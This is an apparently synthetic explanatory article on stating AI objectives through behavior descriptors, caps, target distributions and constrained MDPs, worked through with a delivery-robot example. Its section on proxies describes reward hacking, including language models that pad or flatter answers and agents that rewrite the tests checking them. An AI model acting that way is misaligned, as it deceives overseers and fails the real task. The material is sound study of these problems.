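# Specifying AI Behavior with Descriptors Instead of a Single Reward

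## Rewards, policies and behavior descriptors

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and gradually changes its behavior to collect more of it. Designers use the reward to tell the system what they want, so they have to combine speed, safety, cost and everything else they care about into one number. They can instead specify behavior by measuring what the system does and stating what the measurements should look like. Researchers call such a measurement a behavior descriptor. A designer can set how often something may happen, what value a quantity should reach, how results should be distributed over many attempts, or what range of behaviors a search should find. The choice between a single reward and descriptors matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers intend, because a system that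 maximizes a slightly wrong number can end up doing something nobody wanted.

Suppose a small robot delivers parcels across a town. Its operator tracks the delivery time and the share of the trip that the robot spends on the footpath, where it gets in the way of pedestrians. Cutting along the footpath saves time, so the operator has to trade one off against the other.

### States, actions and returns

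At each moment the robot is in a state $s$, which consists of its position in the town, the surface under its wheels and the charge in its battery. It takes an action $a$, such as turning left or slowing down. Its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. Together with a reward function $R(s,a)$, a distribution $\mu$ over starting states and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the states, actions and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process, $(S, A, P, \mu, R, \gamma)$, where $S$ and $A$ are the sets of possible states and actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

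One run through the process is a trajectory, $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots)$. For the robot that is one delivery. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less if $\gamma$ is below 1:

$$G(\tau) = \sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t).$$

If the robot loses one point per minute and $\gamma = 1$, its return is minus the delivery time in minutes. Traffic varies and the policy may be random, so training aims to maximize the expected return, $J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}[G(\tau)]$.

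The remaining piece is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each pair of state and action:

$$\rho^\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi), \qquad Z = \sum_t \gamma^t.$$

Dividing by $Z$ makes the entries sum to one. For an endless run with $\gamma < 1$, $1/Z = 1-\gamma$, and *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses this form. The expected return is then $Z$ times the sum of the occupancies weighted by reward, $J(\pi) = Z \sum_{s,a} \rho^\pi(s,a) R(s,a)$.

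Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that one can recover a policy from its occupancy measure in every state it visits, by dividing how often it takes action $a$ in state $s$ by how often it is in $s$. A full table of occupancies therefore describes the behavior completely. A reward reduces that table to one number, while a descriptor usually reduces it to a few.

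### Where rewards come from

Sometimes a designer can write the reward by hand. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a thermostat that gets 1 point whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and nothing otherwise. Nobody knows how to write a rule like that for scoring answers to questions about grief or tax law.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by learning the reward from people's choices. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgments of which of two answers is better, and fit a reward model to them: a network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs one number, $r(x,y)$. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))})$, so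 a lead of 2 points corresponds to winning about 88% of comparisons. In the last step the developers train the language model to score well on the reward model without straying too far from where it started:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the leash. The second term is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

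$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence between two policies is zero when they are identical. It is not a true distance because it is asymmetric. If a robot used to turn left half the time and now does so 90% of the time, the divergence of the new policy from the old is 0.37 (with natural logarithms), and that of the old from the new is 0.51. Lambert writes that without some limit on how far the new policy moves from the old, training against a reward model can lead to repeated text, sudden changes of language, or tidy mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers.

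Human preference is no longer the only source of reward for language models. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, describe two others: automatic checks, for instance of code or mathematics, and rubrics, where a second model ticks off a list of criteria. If $V_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight (negative for faults), the reward is

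$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

A rubric therefore combines several separate measurements into one number, which no longer shows which criteria an answer met. Suppose a medical rubric gives 4 points for the right diagnosis, 4 for sending the patient to a doctor and −4 for inventing a drug. An answer that does all three gets 4 of 8 possible points, a score of 0.5, and so does an answer that only gives the right diagnosis.

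### Proxies and reward hacking

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of one numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin et al., 2022) gives the exact conditions on a person's preferences under which this is true, and some reasonable-looking preferences fail them. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis et al., 2022) raises the more practical worry that even where a suitable reward function exists, it may be too complicated for anyone to write down.

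Designers instead write down a proxy, a reward that usually goes along with what they want. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes the problem with this. Goodhart's own version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it. Exam marks, for instance, stop tracking understanding when students want marks badly enough to cheat.

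Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial decision problems (grids, trees and randomly generated worlds). They drew a true reward at random, made proxies at varying distances from it, and optimized each proxy more strongly step by step. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random, this figure is not an estimate of how often a carefully designed proxy fails.

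Reward hacking is scoring well on the stated objective while failing what its designer wanted. A well-known case is a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting bonuses and ignored the race. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal treatment. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

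$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, the robot earns more reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though those two are worth more to the owner. Rewarding both the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice of rooms then earns more reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

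Hackability describes what could go wrong, but as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes, it leaves open whether the trained policy is any good. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking by its outcome, as occurring when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than some baseline policy achieves, such as ordinary human driving for a self-driving car. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that hacking in language models usually takes the form of padding, flattery and made-up reasoning, and that models working as agents sometimes rewrite the tests meant to check them.

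### What a behavior descriptor is

A behavior descriptor is a function that turns behavior into a short list of numbers. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis define it on policies, $\mathrm{desc}: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}^k$, where $\Pi$ is the set of policies and $k$ is the length of the list. Others define it on a single trajectory. In *What are my options?* (2025), which studies path planning on a grid, the descriptor is a string of digits recording the direction of each move in order. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (Wickman, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot's final position and the proportion of time its feet touch the ground as typical descriptors in robotics.

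The two levels are easy to confuse, and confusing them changes the result. Suppose the delivery robot spends 5 minutes of a 10-minute trip on the footpath, and 3 minutes of a 30-minute trip. The shares for the two trips are 50% and 10%, which average 30%. Over both trips combined, the robot spends 8 of 40 minutes on the footpath, or 20%. Either figure is a fair reading of "share of time on the footpath". The operator in this example uses the average over trips.

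Many descriptors have exactly the same mathematical form as a return. Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning*, work with descriptors of the form

$$\mathbf{b}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \mathbf{m}(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{m}$ is a list of signals measured at every step. Put the reward in place of $\mathbf{m}$ and this is the expected return. Their training method depends on the likeness: pick a weight for each signal, add them up, and the total is an ordinary reward that pushes behavior in the chosen direction. So there is no special class of measurements that are descriptors and another class that are rewards. Minutes on the footpath become a reward when a designer tells the training process to push them as far as possible one way, and they serve as a descriptor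 when the designer states what they should be. Even the thermostat's reward is a target temperature in disguise.

### One robot, five specifications

Suppose the delivery robot has four policies available.

| Policy | Delivery time | Share of trip on the footpath |
|---|---|---|
| All road | 30 minutes | 0% |
| One short cut | 24 minutes | 20% |
| Half footpath | 20 minutes | 50% |
| Mostly footpath | 18 minutes | 80% |

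The traditional specification is a **weighted reward** to be maximized, here $-T - wF$, where $T$ is the average delivery time in minutes and $F$ is the average footpath share as a fraction. The best policy depends on $w$. At $w = 5$ it is mostly footpath, at 10 it is half footpath, at 20 it takes only the one short cut, and above 30 it never leaves the road. An operator who has a percentage in mind has to find the matching weight by trial. Roy and colleagues had this problem with a video-game character that was supposed to keep a marker in view 90% of the time and stay off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, since neither percentage translates into a penalty.

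With a **cap**, the operator states the percentage directly by asking to minimize $T$ subject to $F \le 0.2$. The answer is the one short cut. Training commonly still uses a weight internally, but the operator never has to guess it. The weight is a Lagrange multiplier that rises while the robot exceeds the limit and falls while the robot stays within it.

The two specifications can lead to different routes when the town changes. If roadworks lengthen the four delivery times to 42, 34, 25 and 20 minutes, the robot moves to the half-footpath route with $w$ fixed at 20, but under the cap it keeps to the one short cut and takes 34 minutes. The right choice depends on whether the operator meant to set how much delay a quieter footpath is worth, as a weight does, or to limit footpath use whatever the delay, as a cap does. A cap on average footpath use also does not limit each trip. Before the roadworks,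 with a limit of 25%, the robot could take the one short cut on five trips out of six and the half-footpath route on the sixth, averaging exactly 25% footpath use and a little over 23 minutes.

With a **target value**, faster is not always better. If customers expect their parcels after 24 minutes, the operator can set $T = 24$, perhaps give or take two minutes, and the robot gains nothing from an 18-minute trip along the footpath. The one short cut meets this target. A robot that alternates between 30-minute trips entirely by road and 18-minute trips mostly on the footpath also meets it, because its average is 24 minutes, but none of its parcels arrive on time.

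To rule that out, the operator can specify a **target distribution**, which covers the spread of the trips as well as their average. For example, to keep any one street from getting all the robots, the target might be a quarter of trips all on road, half with one short cut, a quarter half on footpath, and none mostly on footpath. KL divergence can measure how far a robot's trips are from this target. A robot that matches the target exactly scores 0. One that always takes the same short cut scores 0.69, and one that ever uses the mostly-footpath route scores infinity, because the target gives that route zero probability.

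The last option is a **map of options**, in which the search looks for the best policy with $\mathrm{desc}(\pi) = \mathbf{b}$ for each value $\mathbf{b}$ of the descriptor. In practice, it divides the descriptor's range into cells and keeps the best policy found for each in an archive. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) states the aim as finding the best solution for every cell. If the operator divides footpath share at 10%, 30% and 60%, the result is the four policies in the table above, each the quickest in its range. The operator then picks one and keeps the rest in case the council closes a road or bans robots from the pavement.

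The search still maximizes reward within each cell by keeping the policy with the shortest delivery time. If the clock stops when a robot drops the parcel at the wrong door, every cell can fill with robots that deliver to the wrong door. The cap has the same weakness, because the robot still goes as fast as it can below the limit. A target value or a target distribution can work without a maximized reward.

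## What a single reward function cannot express

Caps, targets and maps of options are more than a convenience, because a designer cannot always find a reward that leads to the same behavior. For some tasks no such reward exists, as a few lines of algebra can prove. For many more, a reward exists but nobody knows enough to write it down. Better methods of finding rewards can help only with the second kind of task.

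The proofs concern Markov rewards, which, like the $R(s,a)$ defined earlier, depend only on the current state and action.

### Three kinds of task

Asking whether a reward can express a task requires a definition of "task" that does not already involve reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, and a learner, Bob, who maximizes whatever reward Alice gives him. Alice's task can be a set of acceptable policies, with all others unacceptable. It can be an ordering of policies, with some excellent, some passable and some to avoid at all costs. Or it can be an ordering of trajectories, for instance one that ranks any run that reaches the goal safely within thirty steps above any run that takes longer. The policies here are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state.

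A reward captures a set of acceptable policies if they all earn the same expected return and every other policy earns less. A looser definition lets the acceptable policies earn different amounts, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one. To capture an ordering, the returns must follow the order Alice chose.

Abel and colleagues proved that each of the three kinds includes tasks that no Markov reward captures.

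### Always go in the same direction

One of their examples is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, no matter which. A smaller version shows what goes wrong. Suppose a robot passes two crossings and turns left or right at each. It reaches the second crossing whatever it did at the first, and its state records only which crossing it is at. Write $r_1(L)$ for the reward for turning left at the first crossing, and so on, and $V(LR)$ for the return from turning left and then right. Without discounting,

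$$V(LL) = r_1(L) + r_2(L), \qquad V(RR) = r_1(R) + r_2(R),$$
$$V(LR) = r_1(L) + r_2(R), \qquad V(RL) = r_1(R) + r_2(L).$$

Adding the top pair gives all four rewards, and so does adding the bottom pair. Therefore

$$V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).$$

If both uniform policies beat both mixed ones, the left side would be larger than the right, which is impossible. Discounting multiplies every $r_2$ by $\gamma$, and the equation still holds.

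The same equation shows why the looser version of "acceptable" is useful. Suppose Alice accepts everything except turning right twice. If $LL$, $LR$ and $RL$ all earn the same return, then by the equation $RR$ must earn it too. But if she gives 1 point for each left turn, $LL$ earns 2, $LR$ and $RL$ earn 1, and $RR$ earns 0, so every acceptable policy earns more than $RR$.

Alice could also reward left turns in the original task. Bob would then always turn left, which is fine by her. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that for any deterministic policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal, so whether a reward can express a task is a trivial question if the task is just one desired policy. They prefer to define a task as an ordering of all policies, because training on hard problems rarely reaches the optimum, so it matters how the reward ranks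 the imperfect policies that training does reach. If Bob has learned to turn right every time, a reward for left turns ranks his policy below turning left once and right once, although Alice would be happy with his policy and not with the mixed one.

Alice can check in advance whether a reward function can express her task. Expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues put these inequalities into a linear program, which either finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. If the task is a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare them with policies that differ from one of them in a single state. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem.

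They also ran the program on random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, no reward function could express some of the sets, and these failures became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. The exact proportions mean little because no designer asks for a random set of policies, but the trend fits the crossing example, where the two acceptable policies disagree in every state.

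### Rock, paper, scissors

Skalse and Abate give a simple test for which sets of policies a Markov reward can make optimal. There must be a list of permitted actions for each state such that the set consists of exactly the policies that use only the listed actions, leaving aside states that a policy never visits.

The proof has two parts. Given the menus, we can assign a reward of 0 to actions on the menu and −1 to all others, and the optimal policies are then exactly those that only take actions on the menus. Given a reward, each action in each state has a fixed value, which is the best return still achievable after taking it. An optimal policy only takes actions with the highest value in their state, so those actions are the menu.

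In the crossing example, both turns must be optimal at both crossings, because each is part of one of the acceptable policies. A robot that turns left and then right also makes only optimal turns, so its policy is optimal too.

"Play rock, paper and scissors equally often" fails the same test. All three throws have to be allowed, which also allows playing rock every time. A player who mixes the throws evenly earns the average of the three rewards. That average matches the largest reward only if all three are equal, and then always throwing rock earns just as much, so no Markov reward makes even play the unique optimum.

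A target distribution can single out even play, since only even play brings the KL divergence from an even split down to 0. Expected return is a linear function of the occupancy measure, so on the triangle of possible mixtures it always has a maximum at a corner, where the player uses a single throw. The KL divergence is curved, so its minimum can lie in the middle of the triangle.

### What memory can repair

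Bowling and colleagues, whose conditions for the reward hypothesis came up earlier, begin from preferences about what happens, not from preferences about policies. Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences over histories, and over lotteries between histories, exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. Their result lets the discount factor vary from one event to the next. Four of the axioms come from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

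- Completeness: the person can compare any two lotteries, even if only to say they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if $A$ is at least as good as $B$ and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- Independence: a preference for $A$ over $B$ survives when both are mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery.
- Continuity: if $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

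The fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference, covers time. It amounts to requiring that the value $u$ of an event $t$ followed by a history $h$ has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h), \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

An earlier event can therefore weaken a preference about what comes next but cannot reverse it. The crossing task requires a reversal, because left is better after a left turn and right is better after a right turn.

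Putting the robot's last turn into its state fixes this. The second crossing then becomes two states, "came from a left turn" and "came from a right turn", and Alice can give 1 point for repeating the turn, so $LL$ and $RR$ earn 1 while $LR$ and $RL$ earn 0. Many everyday tasks need this kind of memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that should bring coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not had it yet. Researchers often supply the memory with a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress. In a mining task from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), the agent has to find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then the market, where it earns 1 for gold and 1.1 for platinum. Memory can also hold running totals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) mentions recent work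 on goals such as keeping a total within a range. If the delivery robot's state includes a clock, its operator can use an ordinary reward that gives 1 point for every parcel that arrives between 22 and 26 minutes after dispatch.

Adding memory to the state does not let a reward require random play in rock, paper, scissors. Suppose the state includes all past throws and the reward is highest when the three counts stay even. A player can earn the full reward by repeating rock, paper, scissors in order, which is completely predictable. Whenever the state contains everything the reward depends on, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. Preferring the even mixture to every single throw also violates the independence axiom. Suppose the player likes rock at least as much as paper or scissors. By independence, replacing paper with rock in the mixture cannot make it worse, and neither can replacing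 scissors with rock. The result is just rock, so rock must be at least as good as the mixture.

A cap on an average also breaks independence, as Bowling and colleagues show with their own example. If the delivery robot's average footpath use is limited to 25%, the operator prefers the one short cut (24 minutes, 20%) to the half-footpath route (20 minutes, 50%), because only the short cut is within the limit. But if the robot has to go entirely by road on half of its trips, using the short cut on the rest averages 27 minutes and 10%, and using the half-footpath route averages 25 minutes and 25%. Both are within the limit, so the operator now prefers the half-footpath route because it is faster.

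A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that such preferences are irrational. That argument has some force for one person facing one gamble, but it is less convincing for a fleet. If a hundred robots are out at once, their average footpath share roughly reflects how crowded the pavements are, and the operator has good reason to judge that average directly. Given enough memory, a reward can express a task in which the designer scores each run and then averages the scores, but generally not one in which the designer averages first and then judges the average, as with a cap on a rate or a target distribution.

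### Whether one number is enough

In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton made the bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities, including perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. They also held that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, and that solving the general problem of maximizing it would solve the special cases. Their hypothesis is about how intelligence arises. It could be true even though some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward, because an agent might become very capable by maximizing a reward that does not match what its designer wants.

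In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a list of rewards is more general than a single reward, since a single reward is a list with one entry. They agree that one reward could be enough for learning and imitation, but argue that social behavior and much of language involve conflicting goals.

Their mathematical objection is that minimizing a weighted sum can miss some good compromises. Suppose the delivery robot's one short cut took 27 minutes instead of 24, and the operator minimized $T + wF$ as before. The short cut beats the all-road route only if $27 + 0.2w < 30$, which requires $w$ below 15, and it beats the half-footpath route only if $27 + 0.2w < 20 + 0.5w$, which requires $w$ above 23.3. No weight meets both conditions, so the operator can't get the short cut by adjusting $w$, even though it is the fastest single route that keeps footpath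 use to 20%. A robot that may choose its route at random can do slightly better.

Skalse and Abate proved that if a single Markov reward orders policies in the same way as some rule for combining several rewards, then a weighted sum of those rewards does so too. Except in trivial cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express ranking policies by their worst score, counting how many thresholds they meet, or maximizing one reward once another is high enough. There is a similar limit on expressing attitudes to risk. Someone might prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which can be represented by transforming the return so that each extra point counts for less as the total grows. Skalse and Abate show that with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward produces such a transformed return over all possible trajectories. One way around this is to include a running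 total in the state.

Vamplew and colleagues also point to animals, which have separate drives for hunger, thirst, pain and company. These drives work on different time scales. Pain needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait for hours. This is good evidence that brains use several signals, but it does not show that a single signal could never work. Separate rewards also have a more practical advantage. An agent can learn about each one and adapt quickly when its user changes the priorities, though it still needs some rule for choosing between the rewards.

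A strict ranking looks most attractive for safety. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, consider someone who regards even a tiny chance of disaster as worse than any safe outcome. This preference violates continuity, so no single reward can represent it. If a disaster subtracts a million points and saving a minute adds one, a robot will accept a risk of just under one in a million to save a minute. A bigger penalty only makes the acceptable risk smaller. Shakerinava and colleagues show that two rewards in strict order can represent the preference. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, and uses ordinary return only to break ties. But exact ties are rare, so a robot following this rule would take an extra hour to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk, which few operators would want.

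Completeness is also open to doubt. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to give up goals that cannot be compared, or that have no common measure. Bowling and colleagues themselves cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of justice and mercy. A person may have no view about which of the two matters more, which is different from thinking they matter equally.

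### Comparing ways to state an objective

Rewards have gaps, so it is natural to look for a specification language that has none. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 specification languages. It counts one language as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, the first can produce every ordering of policies that the second can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

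Linear temporal logic can express some objectives that discounted reward cannot. Its statements use words such as "always", "eventually" and "until", and a policy's score is the probability that its trajectory makes the statement true. Suppose the statement is "never enter the school street" and the robot runs forever. A robot with any fixed chance of entering the street each day, however small, will eventually enter it and scores 0, while one that never enters scores 1. Discounted reward cannot reproduce that jump in score, because a tiny change in the policy changes the expected return only slightly.

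Rewards can also express rankings that temporal logic cannot. In an environment without randomness, a deterministic policy produces one trajectory, and a temporal logic formula is either true or false of that trajectory. Two possible values are not enough to rank three policies from best to worst, but a reward of −1 per minute can rank routes of 18, 20 and 24 minutes.

Subramani and colleagues also confirm that it matters whether one judges each trajectory before averaging or judges the average itself. For example, the goal "make this outcome at least 50% likely, and don't bother raising it further" is easy to state as a condition on the average. No way of scoring individual trajectories can express it, however elaborate, because any score that favors the outcome also rewards raising its probability above 50%.

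Some languages in the comparison can express everything that Markov rewards, reward machines and temporal logic can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of them is practical to optimize in general. One construction uses a separate reward for every combination of state, action and next state, which means 4 million rewards for 1,000 states and 4 actions. The comparison also covers only policies without memory, so it doesn't show that occupancy measures can fail to distinguish policies with memory. Suppose one robot flips a coin at the start of each trip to choose left or right and turns that way at both crossings, while another flips a coin at each crossing. Both turn left half the time at each crossing, so their occupancy measures are identical, but only the first robot always turns the same way at both crossings. To tell them apart, a designer needs a descriptor of whole trajectories,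 such as the share of trips on which the robot changes direction.

### Rewards that exist but are hard to write

Most designers have trouble choosing reward values before any impossibility theorem becomes relevant, even though suitable values may well exist. Abel and colleagues repeat a remark by Michael Littman and coauthors that it is hard to put a dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

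The linear program that finds rewards is of limited help here because it requires the environment's transition probabilities and a list of the acceptable policies. An environment with only 20 states and 4 actions has about a trillion deterministic policies, and a designer who could list the acceptable ones would have little need for a reward. The program also requires that rewards can take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues proved that restricting rewards to a fixed, finite set of values makes the problem NP-hard, which means no efficient general method is known.

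Even in a small environment, the obvious reward can be slightly wrong. Abel and colleagues trained a standard learning algorithm on a twelve-square grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping sideways. The acceptable policies were very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose a safe direction and relied on a slip to make progress. The algorithm quickly learned an acceptable policy with the reward from the linear program, but with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it came close but never matched one exactly.

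The problem is worse when the designer does not know where the system will operate. Abel and colleagues showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Skalse and Abate describe a class of such tasks, which concern what an agent could do and not only what it does. For example, "always be able to return to the start" is a clear instruction for a robot. If the designer knew the building, they could list every position with no way back and penalize each one. In another building that list would be wrong, and to make a new one the designer would need the knowledge of the surroundings that the robot was supposed to acquire by itself.

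RLHF makes it easier to specify a reward function, but it doesn't help with tasks that no reward function can express, and Skalse and Abate point out that most reward-learning methods assume that a suitable reward function exists. The reward model in RLHF scores each answer separately, so a score can depend on anything in that answer but not on the chatbot's other answers. Suppose three restaurants are equally good and a designer wants a chatbot to recommend each of them a third of the time. A reward model that scores the three recommendations equally doesn't reward the chatbot for varying them. The KL penalty favors variety, but only in the proportions the model had before RLHF, so if it recommended one restaurant nine times out of ten, equal scores won't change that.

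## Constraints on how often a behavior occurs

Limiting the delivery robot to 20% footpath use while it minimizes delivery time is a small example of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). In a CMDP the designer keeps one reward $R$ to maximize and adds cost functions $C_1, \ldots, C_K$, each with a threshold $d_k$. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected return and $J_{C_k}(\pi)$ is the expected total of cost $k$, the problem is

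$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{C_k}(\pi) \le d_k, \quad k = 1, \ldots, K.$$

A policy is feasible if it meets every threshold. An infeasible policy is rejected however much reward it earns. Constraints often concern safety, but they don't have to. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network controller that sends users as much data as it can within an energy budget.

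The expected totals are all linear in the occupancy measure. A CMDP for a small environment with known transition probabilities can therefore be written as a linear program, and a solver can find the best policy directly or determine that no policy satisfies the constraints. In a video game or on a real robot, those probabilities are unknown, so the system has to learn from experience.

### Thresholds as rates

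Thresholds can be as hard to choose as penalty weights. Roy and colleagues mention researchers who first had to train an agent without constraints, just to see what range its costs fell in. Their own solution is to use only indicator costs, which equal 1 when a named behavior occurs and 0 otherwise. The expected total is then

$$J_{C_k}(\pi) = Z \cdot \Pr(\text{behavior } k \text{ occurs}),$$

where $Z$ is the same constant as in the occupancy measure. Dividing the threshold by $Z$ turns it into a rate that a person can state. "Off forbidden terrain 99% of the time" becomes a limit of 0.01. Without this step the designer would have to work out that the threshold is 2 for an episode of 200 undiscounted steps, or 0.1 for an endless run with $\gamma = 0.9$.

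In practice, Roy and colleagues estimate the rate by averaging over a batch of recent steps, weighting each step equally. Longer episodes therefore count for more, just as longer trips do when the delivery robot's footpath share is calculated over all its trips combined.

To require a behavior instead of limiting it, the designer negates the indicator, so "look at the marker at least 90% of the time" becomes "look away at most 10% of the time". With an ordinary reward, the designer might switch from a penalty to a bonus, which can have side effects. An agent that receives a bonus at every step has a reason to put off finishing, whereas a penalty at every step gives it a reason to end the episode early.

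### Training with Lagrange multipliers

The Lagrangian method combines the reward and the costs into one objective:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \sum_k \lambda_k \big(J_{C_k}(\pi) - d_k\big), \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0.$$

Each $\lambda_k$ is a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on constraint $k$. Training looks for the policy that maximizes $\mathcal{L}$ when the multipliers are chosen to minimize it. If a policy exceeds a limit, raising that limit's multiplier lowers $\mathcal{L}$ without bound, so the policy cannot be the solution. If a policy stays within every limit, $\mathcal{L}$ is smallest when the multipliers are zero, which leaves it equal to the expected return. The combined problem therefore has the same solution as the original one.

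The training loop has three steps:

1. The agent acts for a while, and the program records the reward and the indicators at each step.
2. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm improves the policy, using $R(s,a) - \sum_k \lambda_k C_k(s,a)$ as its reward. The thresholds are constants, so they play no part here.
3. The program compares each measured rate with its limit and updates the multiplier, $\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_{C_k} - d_k)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

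Almost any learning algorithm can do the second step, and *SGPC* (2026) lists SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag and PPO-Lag as familiar combinations. If $\eta$ is zero, the multipliers never change and the method is the same as training with fixed penalties, as Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*.

The agent may break the limits while it is still learning. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that this can happen while the multiplier is too small, and that learning may be slow if the multiplier starts too large. Violations matter little in a simulator but a great deal when a robot learns among people.

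### A fast action and a slow one

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The fast action gives a reward of 10 and always counts as a violation, while the slow one gives 6 and never does. The designer allows violations at most 10% of the time. If the agent chooses the fast action with probability $p$, its average reward is $6 + 4p$ and its violation rate is $p$. The best policy within the limit is $p = 0.1$, which gives an average reward of 6.4. An agent that always takes the same action would have to take the slow one to stay within the limit, so its average reward would be only 6.

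The designer could try to get the same behavior by subtracting a fixed penalty for each violation.

| Penalty | Always fast | Fast 10% of the time | Always slow | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 6.1 | 6.01 | 6 | Always fast |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | All tie |
| 4.1 | 5.9 | 5.99 | 6 | Always slow |

Raising the penalty from 3.9 to 4.1 takes the violation rate from 100% to 0%, and no penalty makes 10% the only best choice. The correct multiplier is 4, but knowing it is not enough to determine the policy. It does measure how much the agent gains from a looser cap. If the designer raises the cap by one percentage point, the agent's reward rises by 4 × 0.01 = 0.04.

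Szepesvári (2020), in the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multipliers are enough to solve a constrained problem. Fixing the multipliers leaves a single reward, for which some optimal policy is deterministic. If every deterministic policy is worse than the best random one in the constrained problem, solving the single-reward problem can give the wrong answer. Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors, where every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays all three equally, but the opponent can exploit any strategy except playing all three equally. Similarly, every $p$ ties at a multiplier of 4, but the multiplier would move at any $p$ other than 0.1.

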